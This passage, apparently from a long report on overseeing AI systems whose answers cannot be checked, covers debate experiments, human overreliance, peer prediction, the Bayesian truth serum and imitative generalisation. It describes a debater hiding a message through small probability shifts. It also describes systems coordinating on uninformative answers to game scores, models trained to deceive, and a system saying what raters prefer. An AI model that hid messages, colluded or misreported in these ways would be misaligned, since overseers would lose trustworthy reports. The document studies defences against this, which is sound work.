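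Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any prover, there is an estimator that keeps a dishonest prover's average reward low without needing vastly more computing power. Their limit on the estimator's computing power includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each round can include only a few. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it constructs the estimator using the true answers, so developers would still have to find one by training.

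The protocol can also put an honest prover at a disadvantage, because an estimator can cast slight doubt on every part of a correct argument. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires a condition called stability. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10, because a 10% doubt about each can add up to certainty that one of them is false.

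With d rounds of splitting, an honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). For three rounds, that is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10, so training on fragile arguments would need far more debates. Developers set ρ in advance, and a prover will lose if its only correct argument is more fragile than ρ allows. The protocol can therefore reject good arguments, but its guarantee against dishonest provers doesn't depend on stability.

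A washing machine works only while every part does, so an argument that goes through the parts one by one can fail because of a mistake about any of them. A prover would do better with several separate lines of evidence, such as tests from different laboratories and the reliability records of similar washing machines, so that one mistake wouldn't change the conclusion.

If the conditions hold, developers can tell from the prover's average reward whether training has succeeded, without knowing any of the answers. That would be very useful for an overseer with no ground truth, but the theorem assumes the judge's verdicts in the last round are correct. An early version of the paper also defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who joined the paper found and fixed the mistake.

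### Debates about a text the judge can't read

Many of the first experiments with debates in ordinary language used QuALITY, the set of reading questions also used in Wen and colleagues' study of RLHF. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer these questions, but a year later Michael and colleagues found that debates did. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists the reasons Michael and colleagues gave for the difference. Their judges could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate, and they couldn't read the story at all, whereas the earlier judges had a limited time to read it. In 2024 Khan and colleagues tested several language models as debaters and found that both human and AI judges became more accurate as the debaters got stronger.

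In these experiments only the debaters have the story, so a debate can help just by showing the judge the right passage. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that the advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage. Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the work to mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker AI models as judges, and found smaller gains.

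The size of the gain from debate also depends on what it is compared with. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In the earlier studies the adviser was assigned the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right only half the time. Open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses its own answer, is harder to beat and closer to how people use AI systems.

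Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. They used debate and three other games (Mafia, wargames and a search for backdoors in code) and measured ability with Elo ratings, as in chess. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but the success rate fell in every game as the overseen system got stronger.

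### Three successes in five pairings

Elasky and colleagues let the judge, a weaker language model, see the whole problem, with no hidden text. The judge also saw a stronger model's answer and had to label it correct or incorrect. In the debate version, a critic based on the stronger model also read the answer and decided for itself whether to agree. They compared debate with open consultancy on 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must find the pattern behind a set of coloured grids.

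They scored the labels with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. They also read transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the answer itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
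| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from chance. With a simpler prompt, the judge's performance without a critic improved, so the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points.

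Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers. That rate fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected about as many correct answers as before. For training, accepting fewer wrong answers is more valuable than rejecting fewer correct ones, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the system to give more of them.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a typical success in *When does debate help a weak judge?* A program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to s. The program rejected only values of s below n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and suggested testing n = 3 and s = 3, which is impossible because the minimum for three nodes is 5. The judge worked through that case and changed its verdict.

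In one of the failures, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The judge wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for zero and confidently rejected the objection.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checks the critic's claims. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. With five pairings, this is only a plausible hypothesis, and the successful pairs were also the most capable. When the researchers removed everything after the critic's first statement, the judges in the successful pairs gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases.

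In those pairs, the judge with a critic scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1. The judge seems to have learned what the critic already knew and little more. A critic has no such knowledge to share when it can't tell whether a washing machine will last 6 years or 12.

### Judges who know that the system is usually right

Human judges' expectations may matter as much as the arguments. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 people 48 two-choice questions each, about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants gave their own estimate, saw GPT-4's answer, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI, and gave a final estimate. The researchers told them that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and 75% were correct.

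Half the participants also got suggestions from GPT-4 on how to check its answer. The suggestions didn't help, as that group got 73% of the questions right and the other group 74%. Someone who accepted every answer without looking anything up would have done about as well. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong and thought that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

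After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the answer. Some increase in confidence would be reasonable in that case, though Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Suppose 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 20% of wrong answers and, by mistake, for 5% of right ones. Finding none then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, which raises a 75% chance to 78%. But if a buyer is checking a prediction about a washing machine that nobody has owned, she may find no contradiction whether the prediction is right or wrong, so an hour of searching shouldn't make her more confident.

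An earlier experiment by the same team was closer to debate. Its 192 participants could chat with GPT-3.5 about difficult questions, and half of them also saw the model's arguments for both answers. The model alone got 75% right. People who only chatted with it got 69%, significantly worse than the model alone, and people who also saw the two arguments got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. These were single-turn debates with an old model, so they provide little evidence about longer ones.

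Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the sandwiching experiment by Bowman's team, in which people got 57% of exam questions right alone and 75% with help from a model that got 66%. They suspect that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Participants who ended up with the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model (4.5 on average against 5.6), which is more consistent with that explanation than with careful cross-examination. The scores also fit the explanation. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options gets 57%. If they accept the model's answer on the rest, and it is right 66% of the time on those questions, they get about 80%. An overseer who followed this strategy and knew nothing about the machine's life would accept the system's answer every time.

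Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model as the adviser in which an oversight method beat open consultancy. Elasky and colleagues later beat open consultancy, in each case with AI judges.

### Winning with true statements

A debate can end with the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. Holland and colleagues imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe and the honest debater wins, but it cites only true facts that point to neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but also forms a belief about the cause that nobody has tested. Similarly, a system could correctly defend an estimate of 12 years for the washing machine while citing only evidence favorable to one bearing supplier.

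In a mathematical analysis of doubly-efficient debate, the debater hides a message by shifting every probability it reports by a small amount Δ, up or down depending on the message. If the shift stays within the margin for honest error, the debater's chance of winning hardly changes. Over T rounds, the leaked information grows at least in proportion to Δ² × T until the whole message is out. A debater that halves the shift may therefore need four times as many rounds to leak as much, which isn't a serious obstacle in a long debate.

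The proposed remedy is to let the opponent challenge the average error over many rounds as well as each single report. Suppose honest reports are typically off by 5 points in either direction. A deliberate shift of 1 point can't be detected in one report, but the average of 100 honest reports is typically off by only half a point, so the shift starts to show. The method catches only persistent shifts in one direction, and the judge has to check more samples. These results are theorems about a simplified debate and were not tested with human or AI judges. They concern what a transcript reveals, and don't establish whether a judge would absorb the hidden message.

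### Outcomes that nobody knows

In the QuALITY debates, the story contained the answer, and in Elasky and colleagues' debates, anyone with enough skill could work it out from the problem. But no document contains a new machine's median life, and the debaters may not know it either. Irving and colleagues recognised this limit in 2018, when they wrote that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails can't be useful if nobody ever reveals the coin.

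Part of the dispute between 12 years and 6 is about facts the judge can check now. The wear at 2,500 washes is in the test record, and she can have someone open the machine to look for a hole in the gasket. Debate is well suited to bringing such facts to her attention, including ones the first system had a reason to leave out. But if the debaters disagree about whether the seal will harden in year eight, the debate ends on a claim she can't check. She will probably choose the debater who sounds more convincing, and training will reward that debater for it, just as it rewards a system that persuades an uninformed rater.

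The honest result in that case is a justified admission of ignorance, ideally one that names the assumption the answer depends on. The manufacturer would then know to spend its money on ageing tests for the seal. Whether real judges would reward such an answer over a confident 12 is an empirical question.

Researchers could study debate with forecasting questions that resolve within months. A judge would give a probability before and after the debate, and the researchers would compare the two Brier scores once the outcome was known. The experiments described here all used questions whose answers the researchers already had. Elasky and colleagues chose code and puzzles because they have known answers, and they don't know whether their results carry over to tasks without an answer key.

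## Scoring a prediction against other predictors' answers

When a debate about the washing machine ends on a claim the judge can't check, the overseer can still ask other systems the same question. Peer prediction scores each system's report by how well it predicts another system's report, so nobody has to know how long the machine will really last or follow an argument about it. Unlike the consistency checks described earlier, it compares predictions from different systems. If it works, each system gets its best score by reporting what its evidence suggests, although that evidence may still be wrong.

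### Predicting a peer's report

Suppose the manufacturer asks two systems, A and B, whether the new machine will have a long life or a short one. Both answers are equally likely at the start. Each system has its own evidence, which points to the right answer about 82% of the time, and neither can see the other's. If A's evidence points to "long", there is a 70% chance that B's does too, because both are right 67% of the time and both are wrong 3% of the time.

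A only has to answer "long" or "short". The manufacturer treats "long" as a forecast that B will say "long" with probability 0.7, and "short" as a forecast that B will say it with probability 0.3. It then applies the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, with B's report in place of the real outcome. If A's evidence says "long" and B is honest, A can expect these average scores, where closer to zero is better:

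- honest report: 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.61
- false report: 0.7 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.7 = −0.95

A and B each do better by being honest, so honesty is a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proved this in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* for raters of products, papers or sellers. In a 2002 version by Miller and colleagues, the raters were buyers, and each buyer's payment depended on how well their report predicted a later buyer's report.

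Rewarding agreement would work less well. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) gives the example of someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture but answers "lynx", because other people probably won't know the species. A warning about a washing machine could be lost in the same way. Suppose 90% of designs have a long life and each system's evidence is right 80% of the time. When one system's evidence points to a short life, the probability that its peer will say "long" is still 0.62, so a reward for agreement would teach the system to say "long" too. Under peer prediction, saying "long" counts as forecasting a 0.78 probability that the peer will say "long", which is too high. That answer scores −0.74 on average, compared with −0.67 for an honest "short".

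### When everyone gives the same answer

These results require A and B to share a prior, meaning they start with the same beliefs about how long machines last and how reliable the evidence is. If A thinks B's evidence is misleading and expects B to agree only 40% of the time, A does better by lying. The evidence must also be independent given the truth, meaning that once the machine's real life is fixed, a mistake in A's evidence doesn't make a mistake in B's more or less likely.

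Finally, the systems must not coordinate. Suppose A and B, still with even starting odds, both answer "long" for every machine. Each scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 every time, which is better than the −0.61 they would get by being honest. If A alone switched to "short", it would score ln 0.3 = −1.20. Always answering "long" is therefore also an equilibrium, but it gives the manufacturer no information about the machines.

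People have found such equilibria in practice. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which Gao and colleagues had online workers play a very simple version of the game many times. The workers could see what each combination of reports would pay, and soon moved towards untruthful reports that paid more. Another group received a fixed payment whatever they said, and were more honest. The experiment favoured the fixed payment, because coordination was unusually easy and honesty took no effort. But AI systems in training also receive rewards over many rounds, so they might learn to coordinate without exchanging messages.

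### The Bayesian truth serum

In the examples so far, the manufacturer had to know the systems' shared prior to turn their answers into forecasts. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposes a scoring method that doesn't require knowing the prior. Each person gives their own answer and predicts how other people will answer. The method gives the highest scores to answers that are more common than people predicted.

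*On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) explains the calculation. The main part of the score is the logarithm of an answer's actual frequency divided by the geometric mean of people's predictions of that frequency. Suppose 30 of 100 engineers say the machine will have a short life, but the typical prediction was that 20% would say so. Those 30 each score ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41. The 70 who say "long", against a predicted 80%, each score ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of how the group will split.

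Honesty raises a person's expected score because people's own evidence affects what they expect others to say. An engineer who has seen a bearing wear quickly will expect more colleagues to say "short" than an engineer who hasn't. The first engineer can therefore expect her answer to be surprisingly common even if she knows she is in the minority.

The original version of the truth serum needs a large group and a fixed list of answers, and everybody must still share a prior. Lehmann notes that groups can also earn at least as much by coordinating on untruthful answers as by telling the truth. His review describes a 2019 study by Zhou and colleagues that applied the truth serum to experts' forecasts of long-term energy prices. Experts who predicted a rise of 11–25% or of more than 50% earned high scores, while those who predicted 26–50% scored below zero. A forecast between two good ones should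 not be worse than both, so the method's assumptions probably did not hold.

### Reciprocal scoring

In reciprocal scoring, forecasters predict another group's forecasts. Each group produces a median forecast and earns more the closer that median is to the other group's. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) recommends the method for long-range scenarios, where nobody can wait for the outcome. A group's median is often more accurate than most of its members, so it is a better target than a single peer's answer. Collusion is also probably harder for a whole group than for two people.

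Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea using a Schelling point, an answer that people choose when they want to match each other without communicating. If each group expects the other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate forecast is the natural choice. However, a familiar number can also be a Schelling point. Two groups that know nothing about the new machine's bearing might both choose 12 years because it is the average people quote for washing machines.

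*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the method in two studies. In the first, 1,284 people recruited online made forecasts on ten tasks. Those scored by this method were about as accurate as those scored against real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

This is encouraging, but as Lehmann points out, the participants were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, who were themselves scored for accuracy. The participants had good reason to treat those forecasts as close to the truth. It is less clear what would happen if two groups with equally little knowledge predicted each other's forecasts. An engineer who has privately noticed a weak seal might leave it out of her forecast because the other group is unlikely to know about it.

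In the second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. The teams' medians were fairly close, but we can't tell whether either team was right because we can't observe how many people would have died under different policies.

### A market that settles itself

In an ordinary prediction market, people trade on an event until someone can verify what happened. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, let the last forecaster's report stand in for the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each report, the market closes with a fixed probability. If a forecaster changed the market's probability from p to q, and the final forecast is r, the payment is

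r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Suppose the market gives the washing machine a 50% chance of lasting 12 years, and an engineer who has seen the bearing test lowers it to 40%. She earns 0.06 if the final forecast is 30% and loses 0.06 if it is 60%. Forecasters who repeat the previous number earn nothing, so although everyone copying 50% is still an equilibrium, they would all earn less that way than by reporting honestly.

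A forecaster near the end could still try to influence the final forecaster, so the last few people receive a flat fee. The organiser would give the market a 4% chance of closing after each report to get an average of 20 scored forecasters and five paid the flat fee. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for the scored forecasters if everyone else is honest and enough people with fresh evidence come after them.

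The last forecaster's prediction can replace the outcome in scoring only because she has seen everyone else's forecasts and so knows more than they did. This works well if each of 25 engineers has tested a different sample of bearings, but not if they have all only read the same brochure, because then the last engineer knows no more than the first.

Srinivasan and colleagues left testing to future work, but Lehmann reports two experiments with simpler markets that pay traders according to the market's own prices. In a 2020 experiment by Ahlstrom-Vij, people estimated the share of black balls in an urn, and this kind of market was as accurate as an ordinary one. But very few participants passed a test on the rules, so they may have treated the two markets as the same. In an earlier experiment with 78 people, the simpler markets were slightly less accurate than an ordinary one and did no better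 than chance on yes-or-no questions.

### Do these methods make people more accurate?

Lehmann reviewed over 25 such methods and doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. He argues that they need to work better than simply asking people what they think, because researchers already do that when they can't check the answers, and it usually works fairly well.

Part of the difficulty is that most people don't understand the scoring. Many tests of the Bayesian truth serum never explained it and just told participants that honesty would earn them the most. That claim can be powerful. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people gave away 44% of their earnings when the donation was real but said they would give 77% when it was hypothetical. Among those told that honesty paid, the hypothetical figure was 47%. This shows that the claim affects people, not that the scoring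 does. (Developers training an AI system have less need to explain the scoring, since the reward changes the system whether or not it understands the rules.)

Some evidence suggests that the incentives themselves can improve answers. In an experiment by Baillon and colleagues, participants had to identify which of two boxes was the right one. They could first do unpaid extra work to draw a marble from that box. Those who could bet on other participants' answers did more of this work than those who were simply asked, though less than those who bet on the real answer. The extra work made their answers more accurate.

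The evidence for long-term forecasts is much weaker. In 2020, Mandal and colleagues tried to test peer prediction on them, but Lehmann considers the study unconvincing. They inferred that one version would be best for long-range forecasts partly because it kept users more engaged. The participants' average error was larger than random guessing would produce. Their reports were also compared with averages from a forecasting tournament that rewarded its members for real accuracy, so the participants weren't really predicting one another's answers.

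A more modest use of this scoring is to rank forecasters before all their predictions have resolved. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock scored resolved forecasts against real outcomes and unresolved ones against the group's combined forecast. Across two past tournaments, this identified skilled forecasters better than their past record alone, particularly when that record was short. But the scores on unresolved forecasts were a good guide to skill in only one tournament. A manufacturer could try the same approach when choosing between AI systems with only a few years of results.

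### Scoring language models

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), Qiu, Carroll and Allen apply peer prediction to language models that write full answers with their reasoning. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant scores

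ln(probability after reading its answer) − ln(probability before).

If a participant's answer raises the probability an expert gives to another participant's answer from 1% to 4%, it scores ln 4 = 1.39. If the probability falls from 1% to 0.5%, it scores −0.69. The procedure repeats this for every pairing of participants and every expert, then combines the scores. An answer can score well without matching the others, because someone who has solved a difficult problem can often guess where other people will go wrong.

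The paper's first theorem is that if all participants and experts share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average score. If every participant always gives the same answer, a well-informed expert learns nothing about one answer from reading another, so everyone scores zero. But another equilibrium can score as well as honesty. If every system swapped "long" and "short", their answers would predict each other just as well as before.

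The second theorem allows participants and experts to have different priors, as long as these come from the same population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough of both. The sufficient number is

16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + K/δ),

where K is the number of possible answers, ε is the most that anyone could gain by lying, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. I₀ limits how much one answer can reveal about another, and L₀ limits how much the priors can differ. With three possible answers (8, 12 and 16 years), I₀ and L₀ both at 1, ε at 0.1 and δ at 5%, the formula requires about 1,400 participants and 1,400 experts. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the training experiment used four participants and one expert.

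For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions on 85 subjects. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. (Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters and was never given the correct answers. Training on these scores also worked better than training on direct ratings from a judge with 7 billion parameters.

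The method became better at detecting deception as the participants became larger relative to the expert. It still worked when the participants were over 100 times the expert's size, whereas judges that rated the answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their own size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer does more damage to a weak expert's predictions because a weak expert can't solve the problem alone and relies heavily on the answer it reads, while a strong expert can ignore a misleading answer.

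Detecting lies is a different task from recognising correct answers. The table shows how strongly each method's scores correlate with whether an answer was correct, for participant models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct rating |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
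| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues explain that these correlations are low partly because each answer is either right or wrong. When they averaged scores and accuracy within each subject, the overall correlation for peer prediction was 0.50. But with a 7-billion-parameter expert, wrong answers tended to get higher peer-prediction scores, and direct rating was clearly better. An overseer would therefore have to choose the expert's size carefully. The researchers suggest trying several sizes on questions with known answers, but here again, the results may not carry over to the new machine.

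The method's results also depend on how many participants lie and how large the expert is. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single liar scored worse than the honest models, but when two or three lied, the liars scored better. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored better when half the participants lied, but results were mixed when three did.

A system following Christiano's instrumental policy might believe the washing machine will last 8 years but say 12 because raters prefer that answer. Comparing its answer with those of honest systems could expose this. But if developers have trained all the systems on the same raters' approval, they may all say 12, and peer prediction could then reward them for it.

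### A mistake that every system shares

Peer prediction can fail even if every system answers honestly. Suppose systems A and B learned from the same service records, and both wrongly predict that the new bearing will wear like the old one. They answer 12 years, but the real median is 8. System C has data from a test of the new bearing and answers 8.

An expert predicting A's answer might initially give 12 years a 50% chance. If it reads B's answer, it raises this to 90%, and B earns ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. If it reads C's answer instead, it lowers the chance from 50% to 40%, and C loses 0.22. Training on these scores would push C towards the wrong answer. Adding more systems that learned from the same records would make this worse, because C would disagree with more systems.

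C could improve its score by explaining that the others probably assume the new bearing wears like the old one and will therefore say 12 years. That would help the expert predict A's answer, but it would help almost as much if C's own estimate were 20 years. The score would therefore mostly reward C for understanding A's mistake.

This case violates the condition that evidence must be independent given the truth. If ten systems repeat the same evidence, their agreement is no more informative than one system's answer, as with the ten research papers that relied on one theory. The second theorem allows systems to have different beliefs, but it doesn't solve this problem, because a larger sample from a population that shares a mistake will share it too.

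Qiu and colleagues answer a related objection, that their method may only measure how similar an answer is to the majority's. They tested equal numbers of honest and deceptive versions of models from three families, and small experts still did well against larger participants. They found the same pattern with a model from Wen's team that had learned through RLHF to mislead people. These results are good evidence that the method does more than measure agreement with the majority. But they concern the difference between honest and deceptive answers, and models from different companies can still make the same honest mistake.

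The results by subject are somewhat concerning. Peer-prediction scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics, but at 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Shared misconceptions could explain the negative correlation, although there may be other reasons. Predicting how long a washing machine will last takes some physics, where the correlation was 0.75, but also a lot of knowledge about how people use their machines.

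The idea behind the truth serum can sometimes correct a popular mistake. Goel divided the probability that a language model would give an answer to a question by the probability that it would give the same answer after only a question mark. Choosing the answer with the highest ratio improved accuracy by up to 24 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that the Bible names an apple as the fruit Adam and Eve ate. The models were GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, which are now old. Their training text also probably contained many of the correct answers, but no text records how the new bearing will wear over 12 years.

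The manufacturer could make shared mistakes less likely by choosing systems that rely on different evidence. One could use repair records, another could use laboratory tests, and a third could use a physical model of the bearing. Agreement between them would be stronger evidence that a prediction is correct than agreement between three chatbots, though they could still share an assumption, as could the engineers who judged separate parts.

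The manufacturer could also promise to check a few predictions against reality. As Lehmann notes, a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty even if there is only a small chance that anyone will verify the answer. The manufacturer could choose one design in 20 at random, run its machines until half have failed, and score only the predictions about those designs, multiplying the scores by 20 to keep the average reward the same. Systems would then gain nothing by coordinating, and a shared mistake about bearings would lower all their scores. The first scores would still take years, unless the manufacturer relied on accelerated tests.

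## Extending human judgement to cases nobody can label

The manufacturer has complete records for many old washing machines and none for the new one. Developers could try to control how the system generalizes from the old machines to the new one, instead of checking its prediction afterwards. As with the models of coma patients, systems that fit the old records equally well can disagree about new cases. In ordinary training, the choice between such systems depends on technical details that nobody selected for producing sensible predictions about new machines, such as which network the training algorithm finds most easily.

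In *Learning the prior* (2020), Christiano proposed using human judgement to make that choice. He thought this might solve the problem of inaccessible information, which he had written about roughly a month earlier. Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*.

### Searching for background assumptions

With only a few old machines and a few new ones, an engineer could study the records and make the forecasts herself. If there were thousands of new designs, the manufacturer could pay engineers to forecast a random sample, train a model to imitate them, and use it to forecast the rest. Because the sample is random, the remaining designs would be like those in the training data, and neural networks are most reliable on such cases.

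Christiano's method deals with the harder case in which there are also too many old records for anyone to read. A computer searches for Z, a text of background assumptions, such as how quickly bearings wear. People judge how plausible Z is before seeing any records, which gives Prior(Z). They also take one old machine x at a time, assume that Z is true, and estimate the probability of its actual outcome y. The search looks for the Z that maximises

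log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

where Σ means adding up the terms for all the old machines. People then use the best Z to forecast a random sample of new machines, and a model learns to imitate those forecasts and makes the rest. The search itself needs far more judgements than people can supply, so models learn to imitate those too.

By Bayes' rule, the sum equals the logarithm of Z's probability given all the records, plus a constant. The search therefore finds the assumptions a person would consider most probable after reading every record, although nobody has to read more than one at a time. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that the search picks a single best Z. Christiano wanted Z to express uncertainty as well, for example by giving a range of possible wear rates.

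People also have to make their forecasts using Z. If developers only rewarded a system for accurate predictions with plausible explanations, its explanations could be unrelated to how it made the predictions. Here, if Z leaves out the useful information, people forecast the old machines less accurately, and the search rejects that Z.

### Bearing size or logo colour

Suppose the manufacturer has records for 100 old designs. Forty of the 50 designs with a large bearing had a median life of at least 12 years, compared with only 10 of the 50 with a small bearing. The company happened to put a blue logo on every design with a large bearing and a grey logo on the others.

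Two assumptions fit these records equally well. Under the first, a design has an 80% chance of a 12-year median if its bearing is large and 20% if it is small. Under the second, the chance is 80% if the logo is blue and 20% if it is grey. Under either assumption, the observed outcome had a probability of 80% for 80 designs and 20% for the other 20, so the log probabilities sum to 80 ln 0.8 + 20 ln 0.2 = −50.04. Before seeing the records, the engineers give the bearing assumption a probability of 1 in 10 and the logo assumption 1 in 10,000.

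| | Bearing size | Logo colour |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the prior | −2.30 | −9.21 |
| Sum over 100 old designs | −50.04 | −50.04 |
| Total | −52.34 | −59.25 |
| Chance of a 12-year median for a new design with a small bearing and a blue logo | 20% | 80% |

The bearing assumption is selected, and people who use it give the new design a 20% chance. A network that learned directly from the records and product photographs might have used the logo, which is easier to see. Barnes's own example is a set of photographs in which every husky stands on snow. A network can learn to call a dog a husky if the bottom of the picture is white, but even people who have never heard of huskies find it more plausible that the word refers to a fluffy, wolf-like dog.

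The overseer only needs to judge whether bearings or logos are more likely to affect how long a machine lasts, which almost anybody can do, even though she still has no opinion about whether the new machine will last 12 years.

Enough evidence can outweigh her judgement. Suppose the records also include designs with a small bearing and a blue logo. Each one that lasts 12 years multiplies the odds of the logo assumption over the bearing assumption by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Five of them multiply the odds by 1,024, which just exceeds the engineers' thousandfold preference for the bearing. The logo assumption could be right, for instance if a better factory made all the machines with blue logos.

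But when the old records can't show which assumption is right, the forecast depends entirely on people's prior. If the engineers are confident that the new seal will harden like the old one, the search will select that assumption, and every forecast for year eight and beyond will rely on it.

### Objections and Christiano's replies

A few pages of text can't hold everything a network learns from ten million service records. Christiano acknowledged that forecasts made this way would be worse than those of a person who had spent years practising on the same data. He suggested Z could instead be as large as a library, which people would consult with the help of amplification or debate. He later said, in the discussion below his post, that he had mostly moved away from this idea. He expected Z to be about the size of the network and thought it might have to "look quite a lot like the weights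 of a neural network". People can't read a network's weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers, so a Z like that would leave them with nearly the same problem they started with.

Barnes suggests making Z a neural network with written notes about what its parts do. The notes might identify one part that detects a dog's ears and another that detects huskies. People would then judge whether the network's structure fits the notes. They would consider the husky note implausible if that part responded only to snow and not to the ears, tail or coat. Barnes doesn't know whether any set of notes would let people understand a network well enough to use everything it has learned. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, she said on a podcast that nobody had a version in mind that "actually seems like it would work", although the idea seemed like the right sort of direction.

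The search may also be too difficult. Training a network is efficient because an algorithm can calculate which small change to each weight would improve the result, but no such calculation exists for a page of text. Barnes and Christiano suggest having people propose candidate texts and training a model to imitate how they explore.

People are also bad at stating priors. An engineer can't say whether her prior for a text about bearings is 1 in 10 or 1 in 50, and a long text combines many claims that affect one another. Christiano thought people might find it easier to compare two candidates. The search needs only that comparison, and in the toy case only the ratio of 1,000 matters. People can still get the comparison wrong, but somebody also has to decide to trust any alternative that developers use.

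Daniel Kokotajlo asked about rare failures. Suppose a model learns from N human forecasts, then makes 10N of its own, and gives a disastrous answer with probability 1/(10N). If N is 1,000, there is a 90% chance that no such answer appears in the 1,000 training cases, but a 63% chance that at least one appears in the next 10,000. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees good quality only on average. He still considered the method progress, because without it nobody could tell good answers from bad ones, which made testing for rare failures impossible.

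### Students that outperform their teachers

Imitative generalisation is meant to avoid relying on a network's own way of generalising, whereas research on weak-to-strong generalization tests whether that way is already good enough. Burns and colleagues started this research in 2023 by training a strong language model on labels from a weaker one, which stood in for a human overseer. As *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts, a GPT-4-level model given only a GPT-2-level model's labels recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. For instance, if the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 90% after training on correct labels, a student score of 75% recovers half the gap.

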